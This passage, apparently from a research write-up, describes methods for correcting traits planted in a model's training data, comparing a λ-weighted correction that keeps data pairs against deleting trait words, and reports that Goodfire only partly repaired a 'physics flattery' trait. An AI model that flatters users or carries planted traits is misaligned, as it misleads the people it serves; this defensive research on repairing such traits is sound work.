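where λ sets the strength of the correction. The pair stays in the dataset, so the model can still learn its subject and dialect. In tests with five planted traits, this and two other methods that keep the data intact worked more consistently than deleting the words that expressed a trait, which was less reliable for broad traits. Goodfire could only partly correct the physics flattery, however, so finding the right cluster does not guarantee a repair.
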